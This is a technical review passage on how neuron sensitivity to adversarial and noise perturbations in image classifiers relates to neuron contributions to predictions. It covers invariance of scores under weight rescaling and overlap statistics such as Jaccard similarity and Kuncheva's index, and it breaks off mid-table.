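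If the sign is kept, increases and decreases can cancel in the average. A neuron whose activation rises by 1 on half the images and falls by 1 on the other half has an average signed change of zero, although its sensitivity is 1. Kulkarni and Weng limit this problem by grouping the images by the class predicted after the attack.

### The choice of perturbation

A neuron's sensitivity depends on the kind of perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used targeted attacks to compare sensitive neurons with contributing ones, and untargeted attacks for the ratios above. The difference matters most near the output. Using ten sets of CIFAR-10 attacks, each aimed at a different class, they found that the sensitive neurons were much the same for every target in the early layers but varied a lot in the late ones. An untargeted attack pushes the input toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so ranking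 penultimate-layer neurons by their sensitivity to it would mix neurons associated with different classes.

A neuron that reacts strongly to random noise is easy to disturb, since the noise isn't aimed at any class. When a neuron reacts strongly to an attack, its activation may have changed because that change altered the class scores. The two kinds of perturbation also spread differently through the network. Zhang and colleagues found that the sensitivity ratio grew from layer to layer under PGD. Under Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, the ordinary VGG-16's ratio peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then climbed again. They suggest that the early layers are especially sensitive to pixel noise because they detect fine detail.

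Neuron rankings based on different natural distortions may agree better with one another. *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues, 2019) ranked the first-layer filters of two convolutional networks by how much their outputs changed under blur and under Gaussian noise. It measured the change by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one grid of activations into the other if the activations were piles of earth. It combined the results across images by the same kind of weighted vote as Zhang and colleagues, with ten places instead of 20.

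The most sensitive quarter of the filters was largely the same for both distortions. The two lists shared 6 of 8 filters in a CIFAR-10 network and 19 of 24 in a CIFAR-100 network, whereas unrelated rankings would share about 2 and 6, respectively. Bianchi and colleagues tested only the first layer this way, and they note that filters in deeper layers become more or less equally susceptible.

Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, scored each filter by replacing its output on a distorted image with its output on the clean image and measuring how much accuracy the network regained. They saw more of a difference between blur and noise in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The first-layer filters most susceptible to blur were mainly edge detectors, most of them insensitive to colour, while those most susceptible to noise also included many that detect blobs of a particular colour. This does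 not contradict Bianchi and colleagues, because Borkar and Karam used a different score and compared the filters by eye, without counting how many were highly susceptible to both distortions.

In the six-neuron example, Borkar and Karam's procedure would recover the correct prediction by restoring neuron 5, neuron 1 or (barely) neuron 4. Restoring neuron 6, the most sensitive, would not help. Their score depends on how much a neuron's activation has changed and how much the output relies on that neuron, so it falls between a sensitivity measure and a contribution measure.

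Sensitivity rises with the strength of the attack, but at different rates in different networks. In layer conv10 of the ordinary VGG-16, the ratio was 0.47 at strength 1, then rose more slowly to 0.96 at strength 4 and 1.18 at strength 8. In the adversarially trained network, it grew almost in proportion to strength, from 0.06 to 0.24 to 0.42. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes a similar pattern in whole networks used as models of the brain. The sensitivity of standard models rose sharply at very small perturbations, while robust models needed larger perturbations before their predictions shifted. The ranking of the models also changed slightly depending on whether the attack limited the change to each pixel or the overall size of the perturbation. These results compare layers and models, so they don't show whether the same neurons are the most sensitive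 at every strength.

The size of the change also depends on whether one measures it before or after the ReLU. If a neuron's weighted sum goes from −2.0 to −0.1, the value before the ReLU changes by 1.9, while the value after it stays at 0. Only the value after the ReLU makes sense for a comparison with contribution, because the readout weights multiply that value. Madaan and colleagues define their score on these values, and Zhang and colleagues compared the two rankings in a layer that also comes after the last ReLU. Even when measured after the ReLU, the score depends on each neuron's scale. One can change that scale without altering any prediction by rescaling the neuron's readout weights to compensate.

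### Measures that locate the damage

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, considered ranking neurons by the difference between their activations on clean and attacked images. They decided against it because the difference doesn't show which part of the image a neuron responds to, and designed two other measures for the last convolutional layer.

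Their image-perturbation measure identifies neurons that respond to the parts of the image where the attack most affects the prediction. They copy one small square at a time from the attacked image into the clean one and record how far the probability of the correct class falls, or how far that of the wrong class rises. The places with the largest effect form a vulnerability map. A neuron's score is the Jaccard similarity, counted in pixels, between this map and the neuron's receptive field, defined here as the region of the image where its activation exceeds a threshold.

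The neuron-perturbation measure uses activation times readout weight. For each neuron it takes a confidence interval of this product over images of the original class, $[L_b,U_b]$, and another over images of the class predicted after the attack, $[L_a,U_a]$. The score is the gap between the intervals:

$$G=\begin{cases}L_a-U_b & \text{if } L_a>U_b\\ U_a-L_b & \text{if } U_a<L_b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

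Li and colleagues found that these class-level intervals are more stable than the change on a single image. Because the measure includes the readout weight, it compares contributions, despite the word "perturbation" in its name.

Both measures were tested on a ResNet-18 using 8,200 CIFAR-10 test images that it classified correctly before a PGD attack and incorrectly after it. For planes misclassified as cars, neurons 476 and 214 had the largest gaps. Neuron 476 responded to the wheels and tails of planes until the attack suppressed it. Neuron 214 normally responded to the wheels of cars, but under attack it began responding to the wheels of planes.

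Neuron 403 showed up only with the image-perturbation measure. On a cat that the network mistook for a dog, the neuron's total contribution hardly changed, but its receptive field moved from the cat's face to the cat's feet. Zhang and colleagues' score would detect this move in a convolutional layer, because it compares the grids position by position. It could miss the move after pooling has reduced the channel to a single number, as in the layer where they compared sensitivity with contribution. Li and colleagues picked these neurons by hand, so it is hard to know how common such cases are.

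### A different measure with the same name

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, also define "neuron sensitivity", but they perturb the neuron instead of the input. They measure the smallest change to a neuron's output, Δ, that changes the prediction while the other neurons in the layer stay fixed, so a smaller Δ means a more sensitive neuron.

In the penultimate layer, Δ has a simple formula. Suppose the network predicts A. Adding $\delta$ to neuron $i$ raises the logit of B by $w_{iB}\,\delta$ and that of A by $w_{iA}\,\delta$, so the two classes tie when

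$$\delta=\Delta_i=\frac{z_A-z_B}{w_{iB}-w_{iA}}$$

The numerator is the margin, which is the same for every neuron, so for one input and two classes, Δ ranks neurons by the size of their readout-weight difference. A neuron's activation and its response to changes in the image don't affect the ranking. With more classes, each rival class has its own margin and weight differences, so the ranking can vary between inputs.

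On the clean input in the example, the margin is 3.66.

| Neuron | Readout weight to B minus weight to A | Δ | Possible after a ReLU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.44 | No, its activation is only 2.0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −5.23 | No, its activation is only 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | none | |
| 4 | 1.1 | +3.33 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.7 | +2.15 | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | none | |

The most sensitive neurons by this definition are 5, 1 and 4. They also have the three largest contributions to the margin on the perturbed input by absolute value, in the same order. Neuron 6, whose activation changed the most, can't flip the prediction at any value. Δ is therefore closer to contribution than to sensitivity in Zhang and colleagues' sense, though it leaves out half of what makes up a contribution.

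Suri and Evans consider it an advantage that Δ doesn't depend on any particular attack, but the change it requires may be impossible. Neuron 1 would have to fall by 2.44 from an activation of 2.0, and a ReLU's output can't go below zero. Neuron 5 could in principle rise by the required 2.15, but the perturbation in the example raised it by only 1.4 and flipped the prediction by also changing other neurons.

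To find out whether Δ is relevant to real attacks, Suri and Evans calculated the output the network would give if one neuron changed by its Δ. They then searched for a small change to the image that would produce that output. When they tried several neurons, they ran a separate attack for each and counted a success if any attack worked. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attacks succeeded, with a limit on the change to each pixel. The CIFAR-10 networks are VGG-19s and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s.

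| Network | PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9 | 34.1 | 74.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 50.7 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for large Δ | 49.5 | 27.4 | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 62.3 | 31.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 |

Attacking one neuron is enough to match PGD on the ordinary ImageNet network, but on CIFAR-10 it takes up to 16 attempts. As Suri and Evans had expected, success rates in the adversarially trained networks fell as Δ rose, but only for roughly the first 400 of 512 neurons. The rest hardly vary from image to image, so no input is likely to change their values by close to Δ, yet attacks aimed at them still succeeded. The search only has to reproduce an output, which other neurons can bring about, so a successful "single-neuron" attack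 is weak evidence that the chosen neuron was responsible.

The third row shows a network that Suri and Evans trained with a penalty on large readout-weight differences and on large relative contributions by single neurons. It kept 92.9% accuracy on clean images, and they reported that it resisted PGD slightly better than the adversarially trained network. But the 16-neuron attack succeeded on 66.9% of images, far more than PGD did, so testing with PGD alone overestimates this network's robustness.

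Suri and Evans pruned the neurons with the smallest Δ, hoping to make networks more robust. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered clean accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3, and no amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving accuracy. Removing the nearly half of neurons with the largest Δ made almost no difference. Suri and Evans suggest redundancy as the reason, but the formula allows a simpler explanation. A neuron with a large Δ has nearly equal readout weights for the competing classes, so deleting it barely changes the margin. The classifier relies on neurons with a small Δ to tell classes apart. Gao and colleagues' masking improved robustness because it removed the neurons that changed most under attack, regardless of their readout weights.

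## When the two rankings should agree

Zhang and colleagues found that sensitive neurons contribute a lot to predictions under attack, which they describe as surprising. Some of this agreement between sensitivity and contribution follows from how they measured the two quantities, and some from how attacks work. The derivations below apply to the penultimate layer and are our own except where we name a source.

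### A term in common

Write $x$ for the clean input, $x'$ for the perturbed one, and $\Delta a_i = a_i(x')-a_i(x)$ for the change in a neuron's activation. The readout weights stay fixed, so

$$C_{ic}(x')=w_{ic}\,a_i(x)+w_{ic}\,\Delta a_i$$

A neuron's contribution on the perturbed input is its contribution on the clean input plus its readout weight times its activation change. Sensitivity is the average size of that activation change. A neuron with a positive readout weight therefore moves up both rankings when its activation rises a lot.

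The table splits the contributions to class B in the six-neuron example into these two parts.

| Neuron | Contribution to B, clean | Readout weight times change | Contribution to B, perturbed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

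The change accounts for 83% of neuron 4's final contribution and 93% of neuron 5's. Neuron 3 ranks third without changing at all.

The shared term matters most for neurons that start near zero. A neuron that responds to trucks is probably inactive on most photographs of cats. If an attack on such a photograph activates it, its whole contribution to "truck" comes from the change in activation. The contribution ranking orders neurons like this by their sensitivity multiplied by their readout weight.

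The shared term has a large effect in Zhang and colleagues' comparison because they compute both scores from the same attacked images. Measuring contribution on clean images would remove this link between the scores. Measuring the two scores on separate halves of the attacked images would not, because a neuron whose activation rises on one half will usually show a rise on the other.

The shared term doesn't guarantee full agreement, because sensitivity counts decreases as well as increases. A neuron with a negative readout weight to the target class can therefore rank highly on sensitivity, even though it can't contribute positively. If half of the 20 most sensitive neurons had negative weights, and at least 20 other neurons contributed positively, the two top-20 sets could share at most 10 neurons. Their Jaccard similarity would then be at most 10/30, or 0.33.

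### What a small attack does to the activations

The readout weights also help determine which activations an attack changes. To see how, we need the Jacobian $J$, a table with one row per penultimate neuron and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that neuron's activation changes as that pixel gets brighter. If $\delta$ is a small change to the image, then

$$\Delta a\approx J\delta$$

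In a ReLU network, this is exact as long as no neuron switches on or off (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*).

Let A be the original class and B the target, and let $v_i=w_{iB}-w_{iA}$ be neuron $i$'s margin weight. The margin of B over A then changes by

$$v^\top\Delta a\approx v^\top J\delta=(J^\top v)^\top\delta$$

where $J^\top$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. The list $J^\top v$ has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the margin rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose the attacker may choose any change with an L2 size of $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The change that raises the margin most points along $J^\top v$, so

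$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{J^\top v}{\lVert J^\top v\rVert},\qquad \Delta a=\varepsilon\,\frac{JJ^\top v}{\lVert J^\top v\rVert}$$

Each pair of neurons has an entry in the matrix $JJ^\top$ that is large and positive if the same pixel changes raise both activations. How much a neuron's activation changes therefore depends on its own margin weight and on those of neurons that respond to the same pixels.

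The simplest case is one in which no two neurons share any pixels. If $g_m$ is the length of neuron $m$'s row in $J$, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta a_m=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_m^2\,v_m}{\lVert J^\top v\rVert}$$

Neurons that favour the target rise, and those that favour the original class fall. If all six neurons in the example also had equal $g_m$, the most sensitive would be neurons 5, 1 and 4, which have the largest absolute margin weights, and neuron 6 would not move. In the linear approximation, neuron 6 can move under the best attack only if it shares pixels with other neurons. For example, if its row in $J$ were 1.29 times neuron 5's, every small change to the image would move it 1.29 times as far as neuron 5, which matches the ratio of 1.8 to 1.4 in the table.

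Real attacks follow nearly the same direction as $v$, although they don't compute it explicitly. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the gradient of the softmax loss with respect to the penultimate activations. While the classifier is still confident in the original class, a step that lowers the loss for the target moves the activations along $v$. By the chain rule, the corresponding direction in pixel space is $J^\top v$. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) derives an optimal perturbation of the same form for a linear model that represents more features than it has dimensions. It compares this perturbation with those PGD finds and concludes that successful attacks are predictable from how the features are arranged.

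Zhang and colleagues used a version of PGD that limits the change to each pixel instead of the L2 size. The best small attack then changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of $J^\top v$:

$$\Delta a=\varepsilon\,J\,\mathrm{sign}(J^\top v)$$

This is a special case of a formula that Roth and colleagues give for a family of size limits. The margin weights still matter, but only because they determine the direction in which each pixel changes.

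All of this assumes a nearly linear network. A neuron that is off has a row of zeros in $J$, so the formulas predict no change in its activation. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so a neuron that switches on partway through can take part in the later steps. We can't use the formulas to predict which neurons will switch on.

Roth and colleagues tested the approximation on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They perturbed images in random and adversarial directions and measured how far the penultimate activations differed from the linear prediction. In an adversarially trained network, the prediction remained good up to about the attack size used in training. An ordinary network was much less linear, so the formulas are less accurate for the ordinary networks in which Zhang and colleagues compared the two rankings.

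### Random noise and a testable prediction

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel. In the linear approximation, the change in neuron $m$'s activation is a weighted sum of the noise, with standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{(JJ^\top)_{mm}}$$

This spread is $s$ times the length of the neuron's row in $J$. The neuron's sensitivity, measured as an average absolute change, is about 0.80 times the spread. Neither formula includes the readout weights.

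The top contributors to the target class should therefore overlap more with the neurons most sensitive to a targeted attack than with those most sensitive to noise. Perturbation strength should matter little, since $\varepsilon$ and $s$ multiply every neuron's score by the same factor.

A test would need to separate the effect of the readout weights from the effect of the shared term. The table shows which built-in links each comparison has.

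| Where contribution is measured | Sensitivity to noise | Sensitivity to a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | Readout weights |
| The same perturbed images | Shared activation change | Both |

The best-controlled test would use only the top row. It would rank neurons once by their contribution to the target class on clean images, and then vary only the perturbation.

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues compared PGD with random noise of roughly the same L2 size on a seven-layer network. PGD moved the penultimate activations significantly further, and significantly more in the direction of the margin weights. The alignment comparison favoured noise, because for noise they took the largest alignment with any pair of classes, and for PGD only the alignment with the original and target classes. But they measured alignment by an inner product, which also grows with the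 size of the change, so some of the gap in alignment may reflect size rather than direction. The experiment supports the mechanism behind the prediction but doesn't test the overlap, because they didn't rank individual neurons.

The prediction could fail if the network amplifies one direction in the input far more than all others. Every small perturbation would then change the activations in nearly the same proportions, so noise and attacks would produce the same ranking. This is plausible because Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations align strongly with the directions that the network amplifies most. But a single dominant direction would also make the same neurons sensitive for every target class. Zhang and colleagues found that the sensitive neurons in late layers vary a lot between targets, so their networks probably don't have a single direction that dominates this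 much.

### The overlaps in the example

The three most sensitive neurons in the example are 6, 5 and 4. The table compares them with two sets of top contributors.

| Contribution | Top three | Shared with the sensitive set | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A, clean input | 1, 2, 3 | None | 0 |
| To B, perturbed input | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 5 | 0.5 |

Both rows use the same network and perturbation, so whether sensitive neurons appear important depends only on which contributions we compare them with.

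Neither comparison identifies the neurons that flipped the prediction. For that, we can multiply each neuron's margin weight by its activation change:

$$P_i=v_i\,\Delta a_i$$

This product is the change in the neuron's contribution to the margin of B over A.

| Neuron | Margin weight | Activation change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
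| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.38 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 4.75 |

The products add up to 4.75, the entire change in the margin. Neurons 5, 1 and 4 rank highest. Neuron 1 comes second, despite ranking last by contribution to B, because the drop in its activation removed support for A.

The product score is the same as conductance for the margin, with the clean image as the baseline. A negative product means that a neuron's change worked against the attack. When averaging over images from several original classes, one should compute the product for each image first, because the margin weights depend on the original class. Since the score combines contribution with activation change, it can't show whether the two agree, only which neurons were responsible for the change in the margin.

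### Shifting a neuron's readout weights

The overlaps in the example can change even when the classifier's predictions don't. Suppose we raise both of neuron 6's readout weights from 0 to 1.0. Both logits rise by 1.0 on the clean input and by 2.8 on the perturbed one, so the margin and every probability stay the same.

Neuron 6 now contributes 2.8 to B on the perturbed input, more than any other neuron. The top three contributors become neurons 6, 5 and 4, which are also the three most sensitive, so the Jaccard similarity rises from 0.5 to 1. On the clean input, neuron 6 replaces neuron 3 among the top contributors to A, which raises the Jaccard similarity from 0 to 0.2.

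The same change works with any number of classes, as long as we add the same amount to all of a neuron's readout weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically with ten classes and 32 hidden values. It combined random shifts of this kind with random mixing of the hidden values, and adjusted the weights to undo the mixing. Across 100 such versions of the classifier, no probability changed by more than about $3\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

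Training doesn't necessarily remove the arbitrary part of a neuron's contribution to a single logit. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer has one conserved quantity for each neuron, the sum of its readout weights over all classes. Under idealized training with infinitely small steps, this sum keeps the value it had at random initialization. The neuron's contribution to a single logit would therefore include a part unrelated to what the network learned.

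Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes this part. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, showed that it multiplies the sum by

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Their measurements on a VGG-16 closely matched this formula. They trained it for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 256 images per step. This comes to about 39,000 steps. By the formula, a weight decay of 0.0001 would leave 68% of the initial sum, and 0.0005 would leave 14%. Momentum, which makes each step build on earlier ones, can speed this up. At the common setting of 0.9 it does so about tenfold, and would cut the 68% to 2%. How much the problem matters in practice thus depends on how someone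 trained the network.

Subtracting a neuron's average readout weight over all classes from each of its readout weights removes the arbitrary part of those weights. This has the same effect as Shrikumar and colleagues' subtraction of the average contribution.

### Rescaling a neuron

Sensitivity has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how a neuron's weights are scaled. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines neuron-wise rescaling as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $q$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $q$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(qz)=q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the activation is also multiplied by $q$, and dividing the outgoing weights by $q$ cancels this change. The logits stay the same, but the neuron's sensitivity is multiplied by $q$.

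*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes that preserve a network's output, including both rescaling and the readout shift. Rescaling works for ReLU, but the comparable change for tanh is only a flip of sign, which would leave sensitivity unchanged. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling also works in deeper ReLU networks without normalization layers. If batch normalization comes just before the ReLU, multiplying the incoming weights has no effect, but multiplying the normalization's learned scale and shift achieves the same rescaling.

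If we multiply neuron 1's activations in the example by 10 and neuron 2's by 30, and divide their readout weights by the same factors, neuron 1 falls from 20 to 12 and neuron 2 from 45 to 42. Neuron 1's sensitivity rises from 0.8 to 8 and neuron 2's from 0.1 to 3, so the three most sensitive neurons are now 1, 2 and 6.

| Contribution | Overlap before rescaling | Overlap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
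| To A, clean input | 0 | 0.5 |
| To B, perturbed input | 0.5 | 0 |

The sensitive neurons seemed responsible for the wrong answer before rescaling and for the right answer afterward, although rescaling did not change the classifier's logits on any input.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested the effect of rescaling on real networks, using a pruning method that keeps the neurons whose activations vary most. Like sensitivity, the variance of an activation depends on the neuron's scale but not on its readout weights. Asiaee multiplied each penultimate neuron's activation by a random factor, adjusted the readout weights to compensate, and compared which half of the neurons the method kept before and after rescaling. Two random halves have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33.

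| Network | Range of factors | Variance | Variance times squared readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 256 neurons | 0.1 to 10 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 256 neurons | 0.01 to 100 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, 64 neurons | 0.1 to 10 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, 64 neurons | 0.01 to 100 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Rescaling made the variance ranking almost random. Asiaee did not test sensitivity, but it changes with scale just as the standard deviation does, so it would probably do about as badly. The last column multiplies the variance by the sum of the neuron's squared readout weights, which cancels the scale. However, the readout shift can still change this score. Neuron 6 would score zero in the original example but above zero after we add 1.0 to both its readout weights.

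Such extreme factors probably exaggerate the problem for trained networks. Kunin and colleagues found that strong enough weight decay drives the sizes of the weights entering and leaving a layer's neurons toward balance, which would leave less room for arbitrary differences in scale. A neuron with large readout weights would then tend to have large incoming weights too, and so react more to noise. The noise ranking might therefore overlap with the contribution ranking more than expected by chance, even though its formula contains no readout weights.

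### Scores that survive both changes

A score that reflects what the classifier computes should not depend on either change. The table shows which scores meet this requirement.

| Score | After a readout shift | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to one logit | Changes | Same |
| Contribution minus its average over classes | Same | Same |
| Contribution to the margin | Same | Same |
| Margin weight times activation change | Same | Same |
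| Sensitivity | Same | Changes |
| Sensitivity ratio | Same | Same |
| Δ, from Suri and Evans | Same | Changes |
| Variance times squared readout weights, from Asiaee | Changes | Same |

Zhang and colleagues compare a neuron's contribution to one logit with sensitivity. Shifting the readout weights can change the contribution, and rescaling can change the sensitivity. The overlap they report therefore depends partly on the particular weights that training produced, and it could differ in another network with identical predictions.

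One way to fix this is to replace sensitivity with the sensitivity ratio and single-logit contribution with contribution to the margin. But the ratio leaves out neurons that are inactive on the clean image, including many that an attack activates.

A better option is to rank neurons by the absolute value of their contribution to the margin on the clean input, then compare that ranking with one based on the absolute change in each contribution. In the example, neurons 1, 2 and 4 have the largest clean contributions, and neurons 5, 1 and 4 have the largest changes. The two sets share two of their four distinct neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Neither a readout shift nor rescaling changes this value.

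## Jaccard similarity and other measures of overlap

Several comparisons in the six-neuron example gave a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. That value means little in such a small example, because two sets of three neurons picked at random from six have a similarity of at least 0.5 half the time. For two sets of 20 in a layer of 512 neurons, a similarity near 0.5 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

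If two sets of $k$ neurons share $m$, they contain $2k-m$ different neurons in all, so

$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m}$$

Each neuron that drops out of the overlap lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so the Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of neurons in common. The table gives both measures for $k=20$.

| Neurons shared | Share of each set | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.14 |
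| 10 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 15 | 75% | 0.60 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.90 |

To convert back, the share is $2J/(1+J)$. A similarity of 0.5 means that the sets have two thirds of their neurons in common.

### The chance level

Suppose the two rankings of a layer's $n$ neurons are unrelated. Each neuron in the first set then has probability $k/n$ of also being in the second, so the expected number shared is $k^2/n$. For $k=20$ and $n=512$ this is 0.78. Putting it into the Jaccard formula, and writing $p=k/n$ for the fraction of the layer in each set, gives

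$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is about 0.02 for 20 neurons out of 512. It rises to 0.05 if each set is 10% of the layer, 0.18 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. A similarity of 0.33 is thus about 16 times the chance level for the top 20 of 512, and no better than chance for two halves of a layer.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing exactly $m$ neurons by chance:

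$$P(m)=\frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{n-k}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

When two unrelated rankings are compared on their top 20 of 512 neurons, they share no neurons 44% of the time, one 38% of the time and two 14% of the time. The probability of sharing five or more is about 1 in 1,700. Five shared neurons give a similarity of only 0.14, so a low value can still be strong evidence that the rankings are related. Ecologists face the same problem when they ask whether two species live at the same sites more often than unrelated species would, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* develops significance tests for this kind of overlap.

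Inactive neurons make this test too lenient. Suppose 412 of the 512 neurons have zero activation on every clean and attacked image. They score zero on both measures, so they can't enter either set as long as enough other neurons score above zero. Both sets then come from the remaining 100 neurons, and unrelated rankings share four of these on average. The probability of sharing five or more is 0.36, compared with 0.0006 when calculated over all 512 neurons.

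Only neurons that can enter neither set should be left out of the count. A neuron with a negative readout weight can't be a top contributor, but it can be highly sensitive. If the rankings are otherwise unrelated, each top contributor still has the same chance of being in the sensitive set as any other neuron in the count, so neurons with negative weights should stay in.

Even after inactive neurons are removed, neurons with large activations tend to score high on both measures. The size of these activations may be partly arbitrary, because rescaling a neuron can change its sensitivity without changing any prediction. A permutation test can account for activation size. The analyst groups neurons with similar average activations on clean images, shuffles the sensitivity scores within each group, and counts the overlap again. After thousands of repetitions, the proportion of shuffles with at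 least the observed overlap estimates how often activation size alone would produce an overlap that large.

If group $g$ has $n_g$ neurons, of which $s_g$ are in one set and $t_g$ in the other, the shuffled sets share on average

$$\sum_g\frac{s_g\,t_g}{n_g}$$

Suppose each set of 20 neurons contains 16 of the 64 most active neurons in a layer of 512, and four of the other 448. The expected overlap is then $16\times16/64+4\times4/448$, or about 4.0 neurons instead of 0.78.

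### The size of the sets and the cut-off

Since the chance level rises with $k$, Jaccard similarity tends to rise with it even if the rankings agree no better. The standard correction comes from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. Feature selection means choosing which input variables a classifier should use, and researchers in that field compare lists of variables much as one would compare lists of neurons. Kuncheva's index subtracts the overlap expected by chance from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible value of that difference:

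$$I=\frac{m-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}$$

Kuncheva's consistency index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Kuncheva illustrates it with two rankings of ten features: 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6 and 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5. The table compares the index with Jaccard similarity at several set sizes.

| $k$ | Features shared | Jaccard similarity | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
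| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

At $k=9$, the two sets each leave out a different one of the ten features. This is the smallest possible overlap between two sets of nine drawn from ten, yet the Jaccard similarity is the highest in the table.

*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes Kuncheva's index and Jaccard similarity as the two most widely accepted measures for comparing sets of selected features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 measures against five desirable properties, such as having fixed bounds and reaching the maximum only for identical sets. Jaccard similarity has all of them except correction for chance. For sets of a fixed size, their measure equals Kuncheva's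 index. They interpret its values using a scale from studies of agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, but these boundaries are conventions.

For the top 20 of 512 neurons, sharing 10 gives an index of 0.48 and sharing 15 gives 0.74. These values are close to the plain shares of 50% and 75% because little overlap is expected by chance, so they aren't directly comparable with Jaccard values. For a fixed number of shared neurons, the index also rises with $n$, so including inactive neurons in the count makes it too high. If only 100 neurons are active, sharing 10 gives 0.38.

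Even an index corrected for chance depends on the choice of $k$. In Kuncheva's example, going from three features to four cuts the index from 0.52 to 0.17, and adding a fifth raises it to 0.60. Plotting the similarity for every $k$ next to the chance curve, $k/(2n-k)$, avoids having to choose a single $k$. If the similarity starts high and then falls to the chance level, the rankings agree only about the first few neurons.

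With a sharp cut-off, a tiny difference in score can also determine whether a neuron is included in the set. If the neurons ranked 20th and 21st are almost tied, swapping them can reduce the overlap from 15 neurons to 14 and the similarity from 0.60 to 0.54.

Exact ties can distort the similarity more. Suppose only 15 neurons score above zero on each measure, and the software fills the last five places in each set with the lowest-numbered neurons tied at zero. Both sets will usually get the same five fillers, which alone give a similarity of at least 0.14. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) found this kind of inflation in search-engine rankings when ties were broken by document number. Breaking ties at random avoids the inflation but adds noise, so the paper recommends averaging over all possible orders of the tied items. In the example, the two groups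 of five fillers would then share about 0.05 neurons on average.

### Order within the sets

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini et al., 2021) uses Jaccard similarity to compare the words that were most important to different classifiers. Two of the classifiers differed only in the random initial weights of their last layers. For a sentence from a film review, the five most important words for one were, in order, "fable", "infectious", "cultural", "balance" and "an", and for the other "cultural", "balance", "infectious", "fable" and "an". The Jaccard similarity of the two lists is 100%, although "fable" is first in one and fourth in the other.

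Their main experiment gives another reason to be careful with the chance level. They took the top 25% of words in each text. At that cutoff, unrelated rankings would have a similarity of about 0.14. The table shows averages for four word-scoring methods over 16 combinations of dataset and model. The untrained classifiers kept their pretrained language model but had random weights in the layers on top.

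| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 |
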